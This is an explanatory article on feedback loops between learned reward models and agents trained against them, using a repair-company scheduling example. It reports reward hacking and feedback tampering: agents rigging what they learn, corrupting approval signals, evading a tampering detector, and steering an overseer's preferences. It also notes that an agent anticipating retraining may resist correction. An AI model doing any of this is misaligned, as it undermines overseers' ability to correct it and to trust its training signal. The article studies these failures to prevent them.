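# Feedback loops between a learned reward and the agent trained on it

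## The agent, the preference learner and the loop between them

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that brought high reward more likely. This works well when someone can write the reward down, as in a video game that keeps score, but nobody can do that for much of what people want from machines. For example, people can easily recognise a sensible work schedule but find it hard to define one, and an agent trained on a rough formula tends to produce schedules that score well but aren't what the formula's writer wanted.

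A common remedy is to learn the reward from people. A preference learner collects human reactions to the agent's behaviour, infers from them what people want, and produces a reward model, a trained function that scores behaviour. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise that score. Developers of language models call the technique reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model saves human time, since an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could grade by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and the reward model graded the rest.

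People react to what the agent does, and the preference learner uses their reactions to learn the reward that the agent is then trained on. The two learners therefore form a feedback loop, and errors in either one can spread to the other and back.

An imaginary repair company illustrates the loop. As customers call in, a scheduling agent proposes which technician to send to each one, and when. A human dispatcher sees every proposal and can leave it unchanged, replace it with another assignment or cancel it. The dispatcher is the overseer, and each replacement or cancellation is an override. The company also occasionally shows the dispatcher two possible schedules for the same morning and asks which is better.

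### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, so most systems ask for comparisons. To turn them into a reward, engineers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores that the reward model gives to two schedules, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that the dispatcher prefers A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point lead for A gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

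Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices. For each choice, the algorithm computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the option the dispatcher picked. The penalty is 0.31 if the dispatcher picks A and 1.31 if the dispatcher picks B. If the dispatcher picks B, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to narrow the gap between the two scores. It repeats this process over all the comparisons collected so far.

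The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every schedule's score changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own, and a rise in average score from one reward model to its successor may mean nothing. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random, because people still make careless errors when the better option is obvious. Under that assumption, the 73% above becomes 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

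An override also looks like a comparison, because the dispatcher has replaced one assignment with another, but treating it as a comparison requires further assumptions.

### Training the policy against the learned reward

A reward model is reliable only near the kind of behaviour that people have judged. Engineers therefore rarely maximise its score alone. They subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference policy, which is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the combined reward as

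$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the situation, $y$ the agent's output, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\rho$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The name of the penalty comes from there.

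Suppose the agent can assign a job to either the nearest technician or one who already knows the customer. The reference policy picks the nearest technician 80% of the time. The reward model scores the nearest technician 1 and the familiar one 2. The best policy under the combined reward is proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, it sends the familiar technician 40% of the time, up from 20%. This rises to 65% with $\beta = 0.5$ and above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model's one-point preference is a mistake, the company will hardly notice it at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the mistake will decide almost every such assignment.

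The choice of $\beta$ varies widely. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and suspected the penalty was unnecessary. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the policy's reward by less than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of 52.5%. Even a strong penalty only slows the policy's departure from familiar behaviour, and it gives the reward model no training data on the behaviour the policy is moving towards.

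### Once round the loop

One pass of collecting reactions and updating both learners is a retraining round. At the repair company it goes like this:

1. The agent proposes assignments for some period, say a week.
2. The dispatcher accepts or overrides them, and compares some pairs of schedules.
3. The preference learner adds these reactions to its records and updates the reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy against the new reward model.
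5. The company deploys the new policy, whose proposals become the material for the next round.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes such a cycle for an agent that follows people's instructions. The researchers recorded 55,000 episodes in which people asked the agent to build a tower, trained a reward model on human feedback about those episodes, trained a new agent, and then repeated the process.

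Training changes what the policy does, which is a problem for the simpler approach of collecting reactions once and training indefinitely against a fixed reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the problem to optimisation itself. As the policy moves away from its starting point, it generates outputs unlike those in the comparison data, so the reward model scores behaviour it wasn't trained on. The dispatcher may have compared hundreds of schedules with gaps of about half an hour between visits and none without gaps. If shorter gaps scored well among those schedules, the reward model may keep rewarding shorter gaps until there are none. Reactions to what the current policy does (on-policy data) show whether those rewards are deserved. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people who collect preference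 data use "on-policy" a little loosely, for data from the current family of models. Strictly, the data must come from the exact version being trained.

### How the loop became standard practice

Researchers had trained agents from human ratings and rankings for years before 2017. TAMER, a method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learned a reward function from a human trainer, but in settings simple enough for the agent to learn the task quickly. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks and trained the agent and the reward model at the same time. While the agent acted and learned, people compared clips of its behaviour one or two seconds long, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to gather.

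They also tried collecting every comparison at the start. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies never ended. The reward model had captured only part of the task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) likewise saw agents persistently exploit a reward model's errors only when the feedback had stopped.

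Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, judges saw no difference between a policy trained on comparisons collected during training and one trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the policy with the newer data in 64% or 71% of cases (the paper gives both figures). The continuous set-up was also difficult to run, because a fault in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the team identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. They recommended working in batches, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out the batch procedure that later work repeats, which is to collect comparisons, fit a reward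 model and then optimise the policy.

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, did this roughly weekly. They also compared two policies trained on equal amounts of data. One learned only from comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from a mixture in which a third of the data came from the weekly retrained policies and another third from early models whose best answers a reward model had picked out. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit did not come from having more data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, also describes weekly batches and explains that reward model accuracy can degrade quickly without exposure to the newest model's outputs.

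The interval has since shrunk in some research. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both learners after every 64 prompts, though with a large reward model in place of the human raters. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move from reward models built in isolation to joint updating. Joint updating can let the reward model drift along with the policy, which a fixed reward model cannot do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when the policy and its evaluator adapt closely to each other with nothing outside to anchor them, both can settle on the same shortcut.

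### Three routes from behaviour to data

An agent can influence its own training data through several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not fix another. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted the loops in automated decision systems by the component that a decision affects. Their categories come from settings such as lending and hiring, but they carry over fairly well to learned rewards.

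**The agent decides which behaviour gets judged.** A hiring algorithm learns how good a candidate is only if the firm hires that candidate, a case that Pagan and colleagues class as a "machine learning model" loop. Suppose the scheduling agent gives junior technicians one boiler repair in a hundred, and the dispatcher would approve of 70% of such assignments. Two hundred boiler repairs then yield two judgments of juniors, and there is a 9% chance that both are unfavourable. If they are, the reward model may mark juniors down and the next policy may stop proposing them. The dispatcher's judgments would all be honest, but there would be too few about juniors to correct the mistake, and no more would arrive.

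**The agent changes the people who judge.** Pagan and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that shifts its readers' political opinions through the articles it chooses. Similarly, a dispatcher who objected to back-to-back visits in January may approve them in June. Perhaps six months of experience have shown that tight schedules work, or perhaps the dispatcher has grown tired of objecting or no longer checks. The approvals look identical in the data, so the reward model will track the change accurately in either case. People can also stop using a system. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers, who give up on them, so later training data comes increasingly from native speakers.

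**The agent triggers overrides, which both alter events and label them.** Suppose the agent proposes Ana for nine o'clock, the dispatcher sends Ben, and the visit goes well. The log now contains an override that counts against the proposal and a satisfied customer whom the proposal did not produce. Nobody will find out how Ana would have done. A designer who trains the policy on customer satisfaction, without recording who made the final assignment, rewards the agent for visits that went well after the dispatcher changed its proposal. The closest match in Pagan and colleagues' scheme is the "outcome" loop, as when a lender judges a borrower risky, charges more interest and so makes default more likely. The lender's decision changes the outcome directly, whereas the scheduling agent changes it through the dispatcher, whose judgment is itself training data.

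### Drift, self-reinforcement and distributional collapse

Drift is a gradual change in the learned reward or the policy that no one chose. At the repair company, each round might put slightly more weight on short driving times, until after a year the agent breaks promises to distant customers. Changes like this are easy to miss because each step is small. *Llama 2* reports a case that its developers caught. The third version of the chat model, which learned only from samples of the second, had become worse at writing rhymes. The developers noticed this by reading its poems, and brought the best samples from all earlier versions back into training.

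In self-reinforcement, a behaviour produces data that makes it more common. Some of this is just learning, since good behaviour should win approval and spread. It does harm when the data favour the behaviour for a reason other than its merit. Ziegler and colleagues found an example when they trained a model to write summaries. The original model sometimes copied sentences straight from the article, and those summaries were accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and some apparently checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copied summaries won comparisons, so the policy copied more. By the end it copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet it did well by the loop's own measure, with labellers preferring its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases.

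Distributional collapse is a loss of variety in the agent's outputs, and so in the data that later rounds learn from. Bai and colleagues raised this concern about their own weekly scheme, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on fewer outputs. They partly countered it by giving crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. Without a measure like this, the dispatcher ends up comparing nearly identical schedules. The reward model scores them almost equally and the choice between them is close to random, so even careful answers add little to what the preference learner can infer from another week of data.

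## Checking whether the agent can steer what it is taught to want

An agent can affect its own training data without gaining anything, as when two unlucky judgments lead the reward model to score junior technicians lower. The problem is worse when the agent does gain. Suppose the dispatcher's reactions could train the reward model to favor either short driving times, which the agent can deliver every day, or lasting repairs, which are mostly up to the technicians. An agent that plans far enough ahead may score higher by nudging the dispatcher to prefer short driving times than by scheduling better.

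In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a reward-learning process lets an agent steer what it is taught to want. They study an idealised agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it and plans with full knowledge of how the learning works. But their conditions apply to the learning process itself, so an engineer can check them however simple the agent is.

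### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A history, $h$, is the full record of what the agent did and observed, and a reward function, $R$, gives every complete history a score. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that assigns each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, $P(R \mid h)$. At the repair company, $h$ could be a year's log of proposals, overrides and comparisons. $P(R \mid h)$ would then be the probability the preference learner gives, after that log, to each account of what the dispatcher wants. The definition covers both careful inference and a system that lets the agent type in its own reward.

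A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to finding out about something the agent cannot change. Write $\mu$ for the environment, meaning the fixed facts about how the world responds to the agent, including what each person would answer if asked. The process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ for which

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

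holds for every history. The environment settles which reward function is right, or at least the odds, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment.

A weaker condition concerns averages. A process is unriggable if the quantity

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the interaction onwards. The inner sum blends the candidate reward functions in proportion to their probabilities, and the outer sum averages over the histories that the policy might produce. If the result depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

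Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. A patient can choose an informative medical test, but no choice of test should make them expect to end up more confident that they are healthy. The same is true of an agent gathering evidence about a fixed fact.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the child believes each parent would say.

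If the child knows that the parents agree, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely answers, the process is uninfluenceable, because the parents already share a view and either one will reveal it.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable, since the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, but it is not uninfluenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is the right career, and asking the father would make the child certain that medicine is. This world remains possible after either answer, so both careers would have to be the right one in it, which is impossible. The career in this world therefore depends on which parent the child asks, since no prior fact settles it.

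If the child knows for sure that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. Asking the mother yields a reward of 10 and asking the father yields 1, so the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), guessed that uninfluenceability is like a treatment in an experiment that has no effect on any individual patient, while unriggability is like one whose effects average out to zero.

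An agent can manipulate which reward it gets in each case without changing how likely each reward is overall. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and by default the agent earns its reward when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward so that it earns it when the opponent wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the agent ends up with the reward for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward and loses. Checking the average over coin tosses would not detect this, because the swap changes only how the reward depends on the side the agent plays.

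An unriggable process that the agent can influence is also fragile. In a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong imagines that the child, now a robot, finds one parent's diary. If the diary raises the chance that the mother says "banker" from 50% to 80%, asking her is worth 8.2 on average, against 5.5 for asking the father, and the process has become riggable. Armstrong contrasts this with a ghost that will possess whichever parent the robot asks and give its own opinion. Finding the ghost's diary would change what the robot expects from both parents equally, so the robot would still gain nothing by choosing between them. Armstrong and colleagues proved that, if the set of imagined environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart like the ghost, with the same expected reward function after every history.

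The same contrast applies to a company with two dispatchers. If both apply the same written policy, what the agent learns about one holds for the other. But if each follows personal taste, an agent that has learned their tastes can gain by submitting a proposal when the dispatcher more likely to approve it is on shift.

### Giving up reward under every candidate

Rigging can lead an agent to accept a result that every candidate reward function ranks lower. Take the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and charge one point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. The scores become:

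| Action | Score under the banker reward function | Score under the doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the choice of parent also decides which column counts, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if, from some point in the interaction, another policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. They proved that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward in this way. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half blend of two candidates becomes a half-and-half blend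 of their replacements.

The proof recreates the table above. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different expected reward functions. The proof replaces the candidate reward functions with ones that all score the first action one point below the second. These replacements also give the first action a score of 1 under the reward function the agent expects to learn by taking it, and the second action a score of 0 under the one the agent expects to learn by taking the second. The agent therefore takes the first action, even though it scores lower under every candidate. This can't happen with an unriggable process, because the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function. Any policy that does better under every candidate also does better under their weighted average, so the agent has no reason to reject it.

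The relabelling matters when applying the theorem because, without the one-point penalty, the child's process is just as riggable but asking the mother loses no points. A riggable loop can therefore run for a long time without visible losses, until some penalty changes and the agent starts giving up points to protect its preferred reward.

### What riggable agents did in a small experiment

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a four-by-three grid. Money lies on one side of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope on the other. The father is one square away and the mother two. The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks someone, its reward is the average of the two functions.

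The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which pursues whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. They defined the mother's answer as correct, so the true value of each agent's behaviour is its score under that answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
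|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but its reward function changes only when it hears her, so it spends four extra moves asking. When both parents would say "doctor", hearing the answer would leave the agent with a reward of at most 1, so it avoids asking and collects the money at half value. Under the correct reward function, it gets nothing for the money and incurs the penalty for a move. In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree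 half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong prize for a true score of −0.3, which lowers its average from 5.2 to 2.45.

When both parents would say "doctor", and when all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent's own estimate is higher than the counterfactual agent's value, although its true value is lower, so a company that compared the two by learned reward alone would deploy the wrong one. The researchers built the toy grid to bring out these failures, so it cannot show how common they are. But ordinary trial-and-error learning was enough to produce the behaviour, and none of the agents needed any notion of deceiving a parent.

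### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a different policy. They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote that reward an hour ago, the agent cannot change its goal. If the goal is whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. Designers can prevent this by telling the agent to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. Writing its own reward then doesn't help, because the agent's note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

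To apply this, the designer fixes a default policy, $\pi_0$, and defines

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

This method applies the original learning rule to the histories that the default policy would have produced in each possible environment. The result depends only on the environment, as the definition of uninfluenceable requires. For example, the scheduling agent might pursue the reward model that would have been learned from the dispatcher's reactions if the company had kept its old scheduling software.

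With this remedy, what counts as correct depends on the default policy. In the grid experiment, the mother is right only because the default policy walks to her. Someone also has to estimate how people would react to events that never happened. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent can learn to estimate these reactions if people's feedback follows the same stable patterns in real and imagined cases. They also point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. For example, if the new agent starts sending technicians out without lunch breaks, the dispatcher will object, but the agent may ignore the objection because the old software would have given the dispatcher nothing to object to. On-policy data are meant to catch such errors,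 so the more a designer shields the reward from the agent's influence, the less the reward model can learn from the agent's mistakes.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must rigorously settle a great deal in advance, even what counts as asking a parent. The researchers leave open whether "almost unriggable" compromises exist. The repair company corrects its reward model every week in response to what the agent has done, so its loop is almost certainly riggable too. For a working system, it is more useful to ask how much the agent could gain by steering its feedback, and whether its training gives it any way to discover that gain.

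### Tracing the paths to the reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find where such a gain could come from. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a chain of arrows leading from a decision to a reward. For the scheduling agent, two chains matter:

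- proposal → technicians' working day → score
- proposal → dispatcher's reactions → next reward model → score

The company wants the agent to earn its score through what happens during the working day. An agent that earns it through the dispatcher's reactions may be committing feedback tampering, which Everitt and colleagues class as a form of reward function tampering. They count an influence as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the feedback to work. Timing proposals so that nobody checks them would therefore be tampering, while showing the dispatcher good schedules would not. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another.

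In the running example, a user wants an agent to collect diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them. The agent can also step on certain tiles that flip the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to make both rewards positive and collect all the rocks and diamonds.

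One way to discourage the agent from steering its later reward function is to have it judge its plans by the current one. Changing the later function then earns it no extra reward directly, though an agent that anticipates retraining may still try to prevent corrections. The weekly cycle at the repair company roughly fits this design, because each policy trains against a frozen reward model. Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that learn while deployed. They expect many of their results to carry over to training in separate phases, but they haven't worked out the details.

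Another way is to treat feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward, as in the definition of uninfluenceable. In the diamond example, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. However, the designer has to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss good corrections. The agent also still has an incentive to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues note that this could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully.

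*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the method to "delicate state", meaning anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's preferences. The agent scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under a default action. This removes the incentive to change the dispatcher's preferences, but the agent may still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only where accidental influence does little damage, and proving that about a real person is an unsolved problem. The method also depends on causal effects that experiments cannot identify more than one time step ahead.

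Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy that is easier to build in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, receives approval for the other, and learns only from that approval. If the executed action inflates the scores, the inflated score goes to the other action, which was drawn independently, so the action that caused the inflation gains no advantage.

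In a simulated 3D world, agents collected apples and could corrupt their feedback by pushing the blocks that recorded it. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent that received approval for the action it had just taken, and did not look further ahead, tampered in 18%. Decoupling the approval from the action taken reduced that to 6%, the same rate as for an agent trained on feedback it couldn't corrupt. Penalising the standard agent when a trained detector flagged tampering did not help. It tampered in 84% of episodes because it learned to do so in ways the detector missed. A program supplied the approval in these tests, so they provide little evidence about how human judgment shifts.

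The repair company already has part of this protection. The dispatcher judges each proposal before anyone acts on it, so the resulting visit cannot distort that judgment, but earlier proposals still can. The guarantee from Uesato and colleagues assumes that corruption raises or lowers the scores of all actions equally. This holds if the dispatcher grows more lenient about everything, and the ranking of schedules is then preserved. If the dispatcher instead gets used to back-to-back visits in particular, the assumption fails and the reward model learns the changed preference.

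### Whose preferences count when preferences change

The methods above need a reference point for what the dispatcher really wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when there is no single reference point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person evaluates events with a reward function $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

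In the main example, Bob at first scores conspiracy content at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If the system counts Bob's reaction at each moment, it loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every further step, so over any run longer than two steps it converts him and keeps him converted. If only Bob's initial preferences count, the system leaves him alone. But under the same rule, if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it keeps him one and pulls him back if he loses interest. Retraining the reward model at intervals may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy content.

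Serving a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step at −10.

How far ahead the agent optimises also matters. Suppose the dispatcher scores a tight schedule at −3 and a roomy one at 0, but after ten tight days comes to like them and scores them at +1. Tight schedules lose 30 points in those ten days and come out ahead only after day 40. An agent that optimises over a year will therefore change the dispatcher's taste, while one that optimises over a week will not. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple settings with one irreversible change of preferences, a long enough horizon always makes the change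 worthwhile if the changed person is easier to please. Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem, however, because a system that ignores the future has an incentive to serve clickbait, which earns clicks today but loses trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count, and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Which preferences judge the agent | Main weakness |
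|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Often pays the agent to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock preferences in or leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improvement through the system, and can still reward influence |
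| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the agent must not alter how they develop | May leave inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, with no weight on the future | Permits clickbait and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers declare correct | Someone has to make and defend that choice |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as no system | May leave inaction as the only option |

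They consider standard RLHF for language models closest to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters or misleads its readers can therefore be preferred because it changed how they judge.

The mathematics cannot determine which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story about the same numbers can make Bob's transformation look desirable, as it might if a tutor had led him to enjoy a difficult subject. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people's shifting moral judgments. An AI system should follow legitimate changes but perhaps ignore others, and telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. The system has more reason to follow the later judgments if they reflect more thought, and more reason to follow the earlier ones if the person has stopped weighing the information. *Constructive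 Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that interaction helps create preferences in the first place. On that view, a high rate of satisfied preferences does not show whether a system respects people or shapes what they want.

These arguments show that the failures can happen even when the designer knows every reward function the person might have. Finding out how often they happen requires experiments with users whom an agent can manipulate. A designer can still learn a lot about a particular system.

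### Questions to answer for the scheduling agent

1. **Would another policy have taught the preference learner something different?** The company can alternate two policies at random from week to week, fit a separate reward model to each set of reactions, and have both models rank the same schedules. A consistent difference means that the policy affects the lesson, though the cause may be that one policy showed the dispatcher fewer kinds of schedule. Agreement rules out only a large average effect, as in Carey's comparison, because nobody can run the same week twice.

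2. **Can the agent influence who reviews a proposal, or whether anyone does?** This is the child choosing a parent. A rule outside the agent's control should assign reviewers. The company should also check what score an unreviewed proposal receives, because if silence counts as approval, the agent gains by avoiding attention, like the grid agent that never asked.

3. **Does anything in training reward the agent for changing the dispatcher?** An engineer can check whether the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, and whether the training simulation includes a dispatcher whose preferences respond to the agent. If the model is frozen and the simulated dispatcher never changes, policy training has no route to higher scores through the dispatcher's preferences. Accidental influence remains possible.

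4. **What would the dispatcher have wanted without the agent?** Running the old software on some days helps less than it seems to, because the same dispatcher has lived with the new agent on the other days. A depot that never uses the agent is a better baseline, provided its work is similar.

5. **If the dispatcher objected to tight schedules in January and approves them in June, which judgment wins?** The company should decide before deployment what would justify a change. It can show the dispatcher January's comparisons again and ask for reasons. "The visits still finish on time" is a reason that someone can check against the records, whereas quicker approvals with no explanation suggest fatigue. Until the company knows, it can borrow the idea behind ParetoUD and deploy a new policy only if January's reward model and June's both score it at least as highly as the old software.

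## Turning human overrides into training data

The repair company's dispatcher compares pairs of schedules only now and then, but may override several proposals a day, so most of the evidence about what the dispatcher wants comes from overrides. Each override involves deciding to step in and deciding what to do instead, and one decision can be sound even if the other is poor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to intervene, but the car should learn to stay out of that situation rather than to brake at the last moment.

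Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, therefore model the overseer as two functions. One, $g(h)$, gives the probability that the overseer steps in after the recent history $h$. The other, $\pi_H(a \mid h)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ that the overseer might then take. With $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $s$ for the present situation, the actions in the log follow the mixture

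$$P(a \mid h) = g(h)\,\pi_H(a \mid h) + (1 - g(h))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The methods below differ mainly in which of the two functions they rely on. Nearly all come from robotics and driving, where an operator can take the controls.

### Copying the overseer's action

The simplest encoding treats the human's correction as the right action. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions, but a small error takes the agent into situations the human never reached, where it makes larger errors. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the task's length. A method called DAgger reduces this to linear growth by letting the learned policy act and asking an expert to label the situations it reaches with the right actions. But the expert has to choose those actions without being in control, which is awkward in a moving car and lowers the quality of the labels.

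Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the expert decide when to take over. Every step under human control adds a pair $(s, a_H)$ to the training data, where $a_H$ is the human's action, and training then maximises

$$\sum \log \pi(a_H \mid s)$$

The method outperformed both DAgger and behavioural cloning on a simulated and a real driving task. It does not use the action the human rejected or the steps where nobody intervened.

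Copying assumes that the overseer's corrections are close to the best available. Luo and colleagues prove a bound showing that, when they are not, the learned policy can fall short of the best policy by as much as the overseer does, plus a term for imperfect copying.

### Penalising the moment of takeover

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, trusts the timing instead. If the overseer takes over at step $t$, the agent's last action before that receives a penalty, and every other action receives nothing:

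$$r(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the overseer takes over at } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning then maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The human's actions go into the data as experience, but the agent is not trained to copy them. The overseer can perform the task badly, provided that takeovers are more likely after bad actions than after good ones. The corresponding bound depends on the better of the overseer's skill and the standard by which the overseer judges, so an overseer who performs badly but judges well can still train a good agent.

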